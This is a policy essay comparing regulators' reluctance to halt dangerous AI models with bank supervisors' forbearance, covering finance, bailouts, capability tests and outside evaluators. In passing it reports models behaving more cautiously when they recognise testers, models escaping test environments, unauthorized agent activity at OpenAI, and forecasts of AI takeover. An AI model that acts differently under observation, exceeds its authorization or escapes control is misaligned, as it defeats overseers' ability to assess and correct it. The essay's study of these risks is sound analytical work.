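However, a customer who loses one model can often switch to a rival's. How quickly everyone could switch depends on computing capacity. Suppose regulators halt a developer that handles 30 of every 100 requests to AI models, and its rivals are running at 90 percent of capacity. The rivals already handle 70 requests and could handle about 78, so they have room for only about 8 of the missing 30. The other 22 would have to wait until the rivals could rent the computers that the halted model had been using.

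Customers can also go back to an older model from the same developer, as many presumably did when Fable 5 disappeared. That works if the problem is limited to the new model, but not if the regulator has found that the developer cannot keep any of its models secure, or if customers need an ability that only the new model has.

Halting a training run does not interrupt existing services. The developer might later lose some customers if its rivals' models improved and its own did not, but those customers would have months to switch. So although customers' dependence on a popular model is a good reason to take care in withdrawing it, it does little to justify letting a dangerous training run continue.

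The US government has also limited military contractors' use of Claude, which shows that it can put up with losing some of a leading developer's products.

### Shares, debt and computing contracts

In June Anthropic was a private company, so it had no public share price to fall when the order arrived. It went public on November 19 and closed its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 its shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. If a halt cut that by a fifth, investors would lose more than $400 billion, and the public would know which official had signed the order.

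Investors were already nervous. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, put the AI sector's losses at $500 billion in the first six days of a scandal involving the chip maker Nvidia and its former chief executive. An official who ordered a halt in such a month could expect to be blamed for the next fall in prices, even if something else caused it.

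Still, a fall in share prices harms a company less directly than a run harms a bank. Depositors who withdraw money take cash out of the bank, which may have to sell assets at a loss to pay them. Shareholders who sell get their money from other investors, so the company still has the same cash, computers and customers. It suffers only if it needs to raise new money soon, and even then it may still be able to do so in a bad market. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall.

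Investors who have borrowed to buy shares are more vulnerable, since a sharp fall can force them to sell, which pushes prices down further. Hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since records began in 2013, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report. A few funds accounted for most of the borrowing.

That report was also the Federal Reserve's first close look at how companies are paying for AI data centers. It found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had about $800 billion of recorded debt and more than $3 trillion of other commitments that do not count as debt (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

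| Commitment | What the company has promised | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | To rent a data center once it is ready | More than $1 trillion |
| Take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | To pay for a service whether or not it uses it, or to cover the loss if chips or buildings resell for less than expected | More than $2 trillion |

The Federal Reserve warned against adding these sums to the debt, because they are the largest amounts the companies might have to pay, spread over many years.

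Smaller firms depend on these promises. A data-center company with weak credit can borrow because a large technology company has agreed to rent the building. Cloud companies and chip makers have also invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy or rent computing from those investors, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

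These links could make a halt to a training run more costly than it looks. Suppose a developer earns 30 a year from its existing models and owes a data-center company 50 a year under a take-or-pay contract for computing. Investors cover the missing 20 because they expect the next model to earn much more. If a regulator then stops that model's training, the developer still earns 30 and owes 50. If its investors lose confidence and stop covering the gap, the data-center company gets only 30 and may default on its own loans. The loss then falls on whichever larger company guaranteed the loans, or on the lenders if nobody did. If everyone expects the halt to last six weeks, though, the investors will probably keep paying.

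It is hard to say how far such losses would spread. Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold most of the riskier loans, and Barr warned that this can worsen a sell-off because investors do not know who will bear the losses. The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, private lenders and utilities involved in the boom. Losing a tenth of that would cost them about 0.6 percent of the combined assets of the eight systemically important American banks, which would be painful but much less than well-capitalized banks can absorb.

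Barr was less concerned about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had strong capital. The Federal Reserve also called the banking system sound and resilient, and noted that strong cash flows had reduced the big cloud companies' need to borrow until 2026 (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026).

AI companies owe far less relative to their value than banks do. The bank in the worked example owes 100 on assets of 105. A House resolution that Casar (2026) submitted puts the combined market value of ten or fewer AI-related firms at more than $27 trillion. The Federal Reserve's seven companies may not be the same firms, but their $800 billion of debt is only about 3 percent of that sum, or about 14 percent with the other $3 trillion included. These percentages would rise in a crisis as share prices fell,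 but even if they tripled, the companies would still be far less indebted than a bank.

The financial links are growing quickly, though. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. If the links keep growing this fast, a halt will cause more fallout next year than this year. That is a reason to act early, though it might not persuade an official who expects to leave office soon.

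Leicht's essay on AI companies' political strategy, *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, gives another reason to expect limited damage. Much of the money has only been promised, to build data centers and buy chips, and other firms could use the existing data centers. A failed carmaker's factory, by contrast, loses much of its value because it is expensive to convert. Leicht concedes that the assets would sell for less after a crash.

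Most of the alarming figures describe a collapse of AI investment as a whole. A temporary order against one model is a much smaller event, and it could set off a wider collapse only if investors took it as a sign that regulators would restrict other models too.

### Doubts about similar models

Investors might have good reason to think so. Leading developers build their models in broadly similar ways, so a fault in one may also be in the others. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a shared training method has a dangerous flaw, in which case every model has it. If the method is sound, each model still has a 5 percent chance of a dangerous flaw of its own. Before testing, any given model has a 14.5 percent chance of being dangerous. If testers find that one developer's model is dangerous, the chance for each of the others rises to about 70 percent.

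Anthropic found that other companies' models had the same abilities that had worried officials about Fable 5. That was an argument for lifting the June order, but an official could also have used it to argue for extending the order to everyone.

Such doubt does less harm in AI than in banking. If depositors suspect a sound bank, their withdrawals can ruin it. Suspicion of a sound model may cost its developer some sales, but it does not make the model dangerous. Doubt can also lead to useful tests. If testers in the example established that a second model was safe, the shared method could not be at fault, and the chance of a flaw in each remaining model would fall to 5 percent. This generously assumes that the tests never miss a flaw.

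A regulator may also have a reputation to protect, as in Morrison and White's model. According to Anthropic, the US government's testing center praised Fable 5's safeguards. If the government later had to withdraw Fable 5 because those safeguards had failed, the public might trust the center less when it vouched for other AI models.

The worst case for a regulator is a fault that every leading developer shares, because most of the reassuring arguments about dependence and finance then fail at once. Customers cannot switch to a rival if the regulator has halted the rivals too, and nobody wants to rent the idle computers. This is the AI version of banking's "too many to fail" problem. If a regulator had stopped development at every company whose model escaped its test environment, it would have had to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta within a few months in 2026.

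If a regulator is unlikely to halt every AI developer, developers could learn, like banks, that neglecting a safety measure is less risky when all their rivals neglect it too. But each developer also has a reason to be more careful than its rivals. If a regulator halts them, their customers will need another provider, and switching AI models is usually easier than moving a mortgage. Perotti and Suarez found the same incentive among banks that could take over failed rivals.

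If many AI models share a fault and someone knows how to repair it, one repair may work for all of them, and the regulator can order companies to apply it in turn so that some services stay open. Thrift regulators lacked this option in the 1980s because hundreds of insolvent thrifts each needed money to cover its own shortfall.

### Rivalry with China

American officials might also hesitate because a halt could let Chinese developers catch up. Leicht argues that the United States and its allies have a clear interest in keeping American firms at the frontier, and that without government help some progress would move to rival countries. Banking offers only a weak parallel. When regulators closed Washington Mutual, its business went to JPMorgan, and no rival power gained a military advantage. Leicht's precedents include the East India Company, which Britain supported in the 1770s, and the arms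 maker Lockheed, which the US government rescued in 1971. Fear of losing ground to China would weigh most against an order to stop all development. It would weigh less against keeping a finished model off the market, since the developer and the government could still use it. Rivalry can also be a reason to order a halt, as with the June order, which was aimed at foreign users.

### Who calls AI "too big to fail"

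Jeff Schmid, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked in August 2026 whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. He thought it had grown large enough for policymakers to discuss its effect on the whole economy, according to The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*. Schmid did not predict a collapse, but the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did. When the Federal Reserve's staff interviewed 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring.

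Unlike Schmid, who was talking about a sector, Leicht writes about one company. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the company's investments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon backed away from the idea, and Trump's adviser David Sacks ruled out a bailout. In Sacks's view, the country needs AI but not OpenAI in particular. Leicht doubts that AI and OpenAI are so easy to separate, because OpenAI has so many deals with other companies that its failure could bring some of them down and make investors wary of the rest.

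Even so, Leicht thinks a bailout is unlikely. Governments rescue companies that employ many voters or that they need for strategic reasons. American carmakers employed many voters when they were rescued in 2008 and 2009, but OpenAI employs comparatively few people, most of them in California, which no presidential candidate needs to fight for. OpenAI might seem strategically important today, but a crash would make people doubt that AI was so important. AI companies are also unpopular, so rescuing one could lose a president votes.

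In Leicht's view, OpenAI gains less from the prospect of a rescue than from the impression that it is too big to fail. That impression reassures business partners and gives the company an argument against losing the government's support, since few presidents want a stock market crash during their term. The same argument would work against a safety order.

Several Democrats want to rule out rescues in advance. On October 29, 2026, Maxine Waters and Greg Casar introduced a House resolution opposing emergency loans, guarantees and new capital for insolvent AI firms, and for financial firms that get into trouble by lending to them. House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026) presents the resolution as a promise not to repeat 2008. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution and would be the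 first senator to propose one, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). He argues that investors may be taking larger risks because they expect a rescue.

Researchers and campaigners have made the same case. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for help. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that the bank rescue hobbled Barack Obama's presidency and that Democrats should not repeat the mistake. The AI Now Institute points out in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that the government already helps the industry by investing in AI companies, subsidizing data centers and arranging sales abroad. A government that owns part of a developer would itself lose money if it ordered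 a halt that hurt the company.

A reasonable counterargument is that if several AI companies failed at once, the strongest could buy the rest cheaply. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) compares this danger with the railroad busts. The surviving companies would then be harder to replace, and halting one of them would do more damage. Wheeler wants regulators to act before a bust, and doing so would not require a rescue.

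### Why refusing a rescue does not settle a safety halt

A government decides whether to rescue a company when the company is running out of money. A regulator halts a model because it is dangerous, and the company that built it may be highly profitable. Either decision can therefore be made with or without the other.

| | Regulator orders a halt | Regulator does not order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Government rescues the developer | The model stops, and public money limits the losses of lenders and business partners | The model keeps running with public support |
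| Government refuses a rescue | The model stops, and the developer may go bankrupt | The model keeps running, possibly even through a bankruptcy |

Casar's resolution says that insolvent AI firms should wind down or reorganize through ordinary bankruptcy. A company usually keeps operating while it reorganizes, and one that winds down sells its assets, which could include its models. Creditors would want those models to keep earning money, so someone would still have to order a dangerous model shut down.

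The resolution also opposes "exceptional regulatory support", but only for companies facing insolvency or collapse because of trouble in the AI market. It does not cover forbearance toward a prosperous developer, such as a regulator ignoring a failed safety test.

Ruling out rescues could even make a regulator less willing to order a halt. Suppose leaving a model in use would do expected harm of 40, while withdrawing it would do harm of 60 to customers, lenders and others outside the company. A regulator comparing the two would leave the model running. Now suppose the government could spend 10 to guarantee the developer's computing contracts, cutting the outside harm to 25. The spending and harm from a halt would then total 35, so the regulator should order one, but a strict ban on rescues would rule out the guarantee.

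Over several years a ban might have the opposite effect. Lenders who believed the ban would hold would lend less to AI companies or ask for more collateral, so a halt would leave fewer unpaid debts. If the outside harm fell from 60 to 30, the regulator could order the halt without public money. Schiff is counting on this kind of caution when he urges companies and investors to reduce their debts before a crisis.

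However, lenders may not believe the ban will hold. A resolution of this kind expresses one chamber's opinion and does not bind the Treasury or the Federal Reserve. Investors who remember that the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature may keep lending freely to AI companies. A regulator could then face the large fallout that heavy debts bring, with no assurance of money to contain it.

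A separate bill in Congress deals with safety halts directly. Put forward in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to do both. Slowing a model would disrupt customers less than shutting it down, so officials who feared the fallout would have a milder option. But they could also keep choosing that option after it had stopped being enough, as the thrift supervisors did with their informal agreements.

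## Would AI regulators know when to act, and what would waiting cost?

Even if a law let officials shut down dangerous AI models, they would still have to work out which models were dangerous. Bank supervisors often waited even when they knew a bank was failing, whereas an AI regulator might wait because it didn't know a model was dangerous. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the regulator was showing forbearance or didn't know about the danger.

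### Capital ratios and capability tests

Supervisors and bankers agree on what a bank's capital ratio means, even though the reported figure can be badly wrong, as it was at IndyMac and many other banks that failed after 2007. If the ratio falls below zero, somebody will bear a loss. Auditors check the accounts, examiners can open the loan files, and a century of failures shows roughly what to expect of a weak bank.

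An AI regulator would work from capability tests, incident reports, and risk reports written mostly by the developer. A capability test shows what a model can do, but the regulator would still have to judge whether people, or the model itself, would use that ability to do harm, and whether the safeguards would prevent it. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody knows how often a given score comes before one.

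The tests also become less precise as models improve. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need for it, then estimates the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. If a law had set a trigger at 24 hours, a regulator could not have said whether the model had reached it.

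A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it, unlike a loan file, which is the same for every examiner. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models identical tasks but varied the supposed identity of the user. The answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Researchers no longer see this in newer models, which makes the change in behavior harder to detect. Krywko also reports that the field has no standard for a rigorous audit.

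### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a leading developer so far. It examines how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, which a regulator would also want to know because faster development leaves less time to check each model. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

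Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence they could publish was an index that combines scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
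| Anthropic's index, other reasonable ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. If a bank's capital ratio of 4.8 percent were as uncertain as the estimates from Anthropic's index, the true figure could be between 2.8 and 7.3 percent, and the bank could be anything from significantly undercapitalized to well capitalized.

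In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave a much higher number, estimating that AI sped up their own work about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures are compatible. Better models come partly from more computing power, which AI had not sped up, so the research itself must have accelerated by more than two times, perhaps by up to three. Research needs both people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace of research with the same computing power takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times as much work. The model is simple and its inputs are uncertain, and a skeptic could as easily conclude that the employees were exaggerating.

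Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company crosses when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. A regulator who had only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

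METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. One reason for doubt is that METR compared recent progress with a period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

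Even an exact figure for how much research has sped up would mean less than a capital ratio does, because a bank that runs out of capital has already suffered losses. Research can speed up before anything has gone wrong, and people can disagree about whether anything will.

Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His defense of them has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations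 and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Bank ratings are also secret, but the officials who can close a bank see them. METR saw Anthropic's evidence but had no power to order anything. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

Outside reviewers can at least find faults in a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. The report had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. A bank examiner who found a loan file with such weak evidence would normally ask for a better one and could require the bank to provide it.

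### When the people responsible cannot look

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The Federal Reserve had no access to the model for at least three months afterwards, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). About 50 organizations had access from the start, including JPMorgan, which the Federal Reserve supervises. Anthropic added more than 150 others in June. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told the Senate in July that he had been asking for access but that "we are not the deciders".

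The Federal Reserve does not regulate Anthropic. It wanted the company's model mainly to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems and those of the banks. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks feared an outage that would make it harder for them to send money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other parts of the government were in touch with Anthropic, so officials as a whole were not wholly uninformed. The episode resembles the FDIC's trouble at Washington Mutual, where the FDIC stood to bear the losses but had to ask another agency for the files.

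Sometimes the developer doesn't know when to act either. According to a UN scientific panel's account in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized activity by AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A regulator who relied on OpenAI's reports could hardly have understood it sooner.

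### Would a developer in trouble gamble?

An insolvent bank's owners take bad risks because they have nothing left to lose. An AI developer's owners could face a similar temptation, perhaps even while the company is solvent.

Suppose the owners' stake in a developer is worth $40 billion. If the company releases a new model before finishing its safety tests, there is an 80 percent chance that its value rises by $15 billion and a 20 percent chance that the model does $500 billion of damage. In the second case, the company pays $40 billion of the damage and goes bankrupt. The owners gain 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40 = $4 billion on average, so they release the model. Everyone else loses $92 billion on average. If the stake had already shrunk to $5 billion, the owners would expect to gain $11 billion. They would wait for the tests only if their stake were worth more than $60 billion.

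The weaker company is more willing to gamble, as a weaker bank is. But the healthy bank in the earlier example declined its gamble because its owners would have borne the worst loss themselves. An AI model might do more damage than even a healthy developer is worth, leaving others to bear the rest. However, Anthropic's owners have far more than $60 billion at stake, and a company that values its reputation may be careful even where the law would not make it pay.

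Only the banking half of this comparison has been observed. Researchers have seen hundreds of insolvent thrifts stay open, and many of those thrifts gambled. No leading AI developer has yet been close to collapse while a regulator decided whether to halt it. People in the industry instead describe pressures on prosperous companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They also cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $517 billion on computing in the eleven months to August 2026. Such commitments give a company reasons to hurry, but they do not show that it has cut corners on safety.

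The threat of a halt might change a developer's behavior. A company that expected an order next month could rush to publish a model's weights, which nobody could then take back, or to use the model for its own research. It could also become more careful to avoid the order. Anthropic cooperated after the Fable 5 order, but the company was thriving, so its response is poor evidence of what a desperate developer would do.

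### The cost of halting and the cost of waiting

Suppose a regulator suspects that a deployed model is dangerous. Halting it now costs customers, lenders and others an amount H. If the regulator waits, there is a chance q that the danger is real, in which case the model does damage D and the regulator has to halt it anyway. Waiting therefore costs q(D + H) on average. It is cheaper than halting only if

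q(D + H) < H, or D < H × (1 − q)/q.

If H is $50 billion and q is 5 percent, waiting is cheaper only when D is below $950 billion. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured H, q or D.

| Chance that the danger is real (q) | Waiting is cheaper if the damage is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 trillion |
| 1% | $4.95 trillion |
| 5% | $950 billion |
| 10% | $450 billion |
| 20% | $200 billion |
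| 50% | $50 billion |

Under the formula, some suspicions do not justify a halt. At a q of 5 percent, a regulator should wait even if the model might do nearly six times as much damage as the savings-and-loan crisis, which cost about $160 billion in the money of the time. The threshold is proportional to H. If stopping a training run would cost only $5 billion, because no customers would lose a service, then at the same q waiting is cheaper only when D is below $95 billion.

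Officials would argue mostly about q. If one puts it at 20 percent and another at 1 percent, their thresholds differ by a factor of 25, and evidence may not narrow the gap. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause; it also has a section on the many skeptics. Such forecasts concern AI as a whole, so a regulator would still have to work out what they imply for one model, whereas a bank supervisor can start from the share of similar banks that failed.

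Better tests would help by changing q, the chance that a model is dangerous. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. A flagged model would then have a 45 in 140, or 32 percent, chance of being dangerous, and the damage needed to justify halting it would fall from $950 billion to about $106 billion. A model that passed would have only a 5 in 860 chance of being dangerous, so waiting would be cheaper unless the damage would exceed about $8.6 trillion.

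A clean test result is less reassuring if models behave better during tests. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, 25 of them pass along with the 855 safe ones. Waiting after a clean result then makes sense only if the damage would be below $1.7 trillion, a fifth of the earlier figure.

The formula also leaves out anything useful the regulator might learn while it waits. If half of real dangers came with a warning early enough for a halt to prevent the damage, the threshold at a q of 5 percent would double to $1.9 trillion. Officials who want more evidence before acting are relying on such a warning, and sometimes they will be right to do so.

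### Less time, and damage without a ceiling

Warnings are less useful when events move fast. METR's main estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. At that pace, the four months the European Commission has spent questioning OpenAI and Anthropic would equal nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. A developer may also be using a new model in its own research well before the public knows about it. In June, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to develop its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Bank runs can move even faster, as Silicon Valley Bank's did, but supervisors know what to do when one starts.

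The damage may also have no clear limit. In the bank example, the insurer could lose at most the 100 it had guaranteed. Contagion could add much more, but governments can repair much of that harm with money. They cannot do so if an AI system causes mass deaths or escapes human control for good. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that when nobody can undo a decision, control exists only if someone can step in before the consequences become irreversible.

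An insurer that guarantees many banks can absorb the losses from misjudging some of them. If waiting is cheaper on average in each of ten cases, its savings on the banks that recover should cover its losses on the others. Suppose an AI regulator lets ten suspect models run, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one is dangerous is about 40 percent, and if that one does irreversible damage, the money saved on the other nine would not make up for it.

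But a halt can be temporary. Suppose a short one costs $5 billion and gives testers time to learn whether the danger is real. The regulator pays the full $50 billion only if the danger is real. The short halt then costs 5 + q × 50 on average, compared with q(D + 50) for waiting, so it is better when qD exceeds 5. If q is 5 percent, the short halt is better for any damage above $100 billion, a far lower threshold than $950 billion.

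If officials may assume that the damage has no limit, this reasoning goes too far, because the formula then favors halting every new model, however small q is. Officials need some evidence for q as well. And a halt will stay short only if the tests can settle the question.

### False alarms and blame

Anthropic's tests may not settle whether the Fable 5 order was needed. The company called the risk behind the order minimal (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*), and its tests of other models suggest that the alarm was exaggerated. But the restored model has new protections, and requests that trigger its security controls now go to the older Opus 4.8 (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*). Because of these changes, nobody can observe the original risk or say for certain what would have happened without the order.

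After a bank closes, the FDIC takes over its assets, and within a few years everyone can see how much was missing. A supervisor who closed the bank over its managers' protests can point to the loss. An AI regulator who halts a dangerous model in time prevents the harm that would have proved the decision right. Researchers could keep studying the halted model and might find the fault. If they found nothing, the regulator's defenders could still say that the tests had missed it, and neither they nor the regulator's critics could prove their case.

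At a q of 5 percent, 19 of every 20 halts would be unnecessary, and the twentieth might look unnecessary too. Let F be the blame an official gets for a halt that seems needless, and M the blame for a disaster the official could have prevented. Halting almost certainly brings F, while waiting brings M only one time in twenty, so an official who cares about blame prefers to wait unless M is more than 20 times F. If there is also a 50 percent chance that the official will have left before anything goes wrong, M must be more than 40 times F. Turnover can be quick in this field. CNBC reported that Chris Fall resigned as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation three months after the administration picked him.

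However, the blame for an AI disaster could easily be more than 40 times as great, and it might continue after an official leaves office. A self-interested official would then order halts too readily, especially when the company bearing the losses had few allies in government. The speed of the order against Fable 5 is at least as consistent with this possibility as with a careful weighing of the consequences. Bank supervisors seldom have such a strong reason to overreact, because the loss from a single bank is rarely large enough to define a supervisor's career.

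F also grows as customers and investors come to depend on a model, and a late halt leads people to ask why the official didn't act sooner. An official may therefore become less willing to halt a model over time, even though the model is no safer than when it was released.

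## Could a halt be made harder to postpone?

Congress dealt with reluctant bank supervisors by making part of their decision in advance, and several 2026 proposals would do something similar for AI. Most of them openly borrow from banking. But bankers and supervisors found ways around many of the banking rules. Some examiners only gave advice, banks supplied the figures that triggered the rules, and deadlines often started running too late.

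### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company kept its safety promises, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

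Anthropic took the first step alone. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access by mid-October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators.

Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of bank supervision and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that Amodei's evaluators are not supervisors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of the CNBC article, gives her reasons. Examiners can make a large bank drop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. The evaluators could investigate and report, but they could not stop a training run or a release. If the company also picks them, decides what they see and may ignore their conclusions,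 Hill thinks they look like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto. He thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision by documenting risks it had missed. Washington Mutual's managers had that information, in hundreds of findings from examiners, and carried on anyway. But those findings were confidential, while METR can publish its findings. Within a week of METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was speeding up, the company said it had met its own threshold for accelerated research, though it may have been about to say so regardless.

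Publication helps only if the evaluators are independent enough to criticize the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. But in May METR publicly judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not support its own conclusion, which an evaluator unwilling to criticize Anthropic would hardly have done.

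Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm auditing at Berkeley, told CNBC that a body independent of the companies should decide who may evaluate them, what the evaluators can examine and who must receive the findings. Anthropic has accepted part of this. Its June legislative proposals would require evaluators without financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

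### Changing what happens when officials do nothing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

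The speed limit comes closest to a halt, because a company that reached it would have to hold back. It would also be very hard to enforce. If the limit were twice the old pace, no one could have told from METR's data on Anthropic whether the company was breaking it, because reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* also suggests speed limits, but adds that a responsible outside party should approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI rapidly. Under an approval rule, an official who puts off approving a training run keeps it from starting, whereas a supervisor who puts off closing a bank leaves it open. Officials could then show forbearance only by giving approval, though they may still do so under pressure. Ohio's regulators kept approving new branches for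 Home State Savings Bank for years after their examiners had called for strong action.

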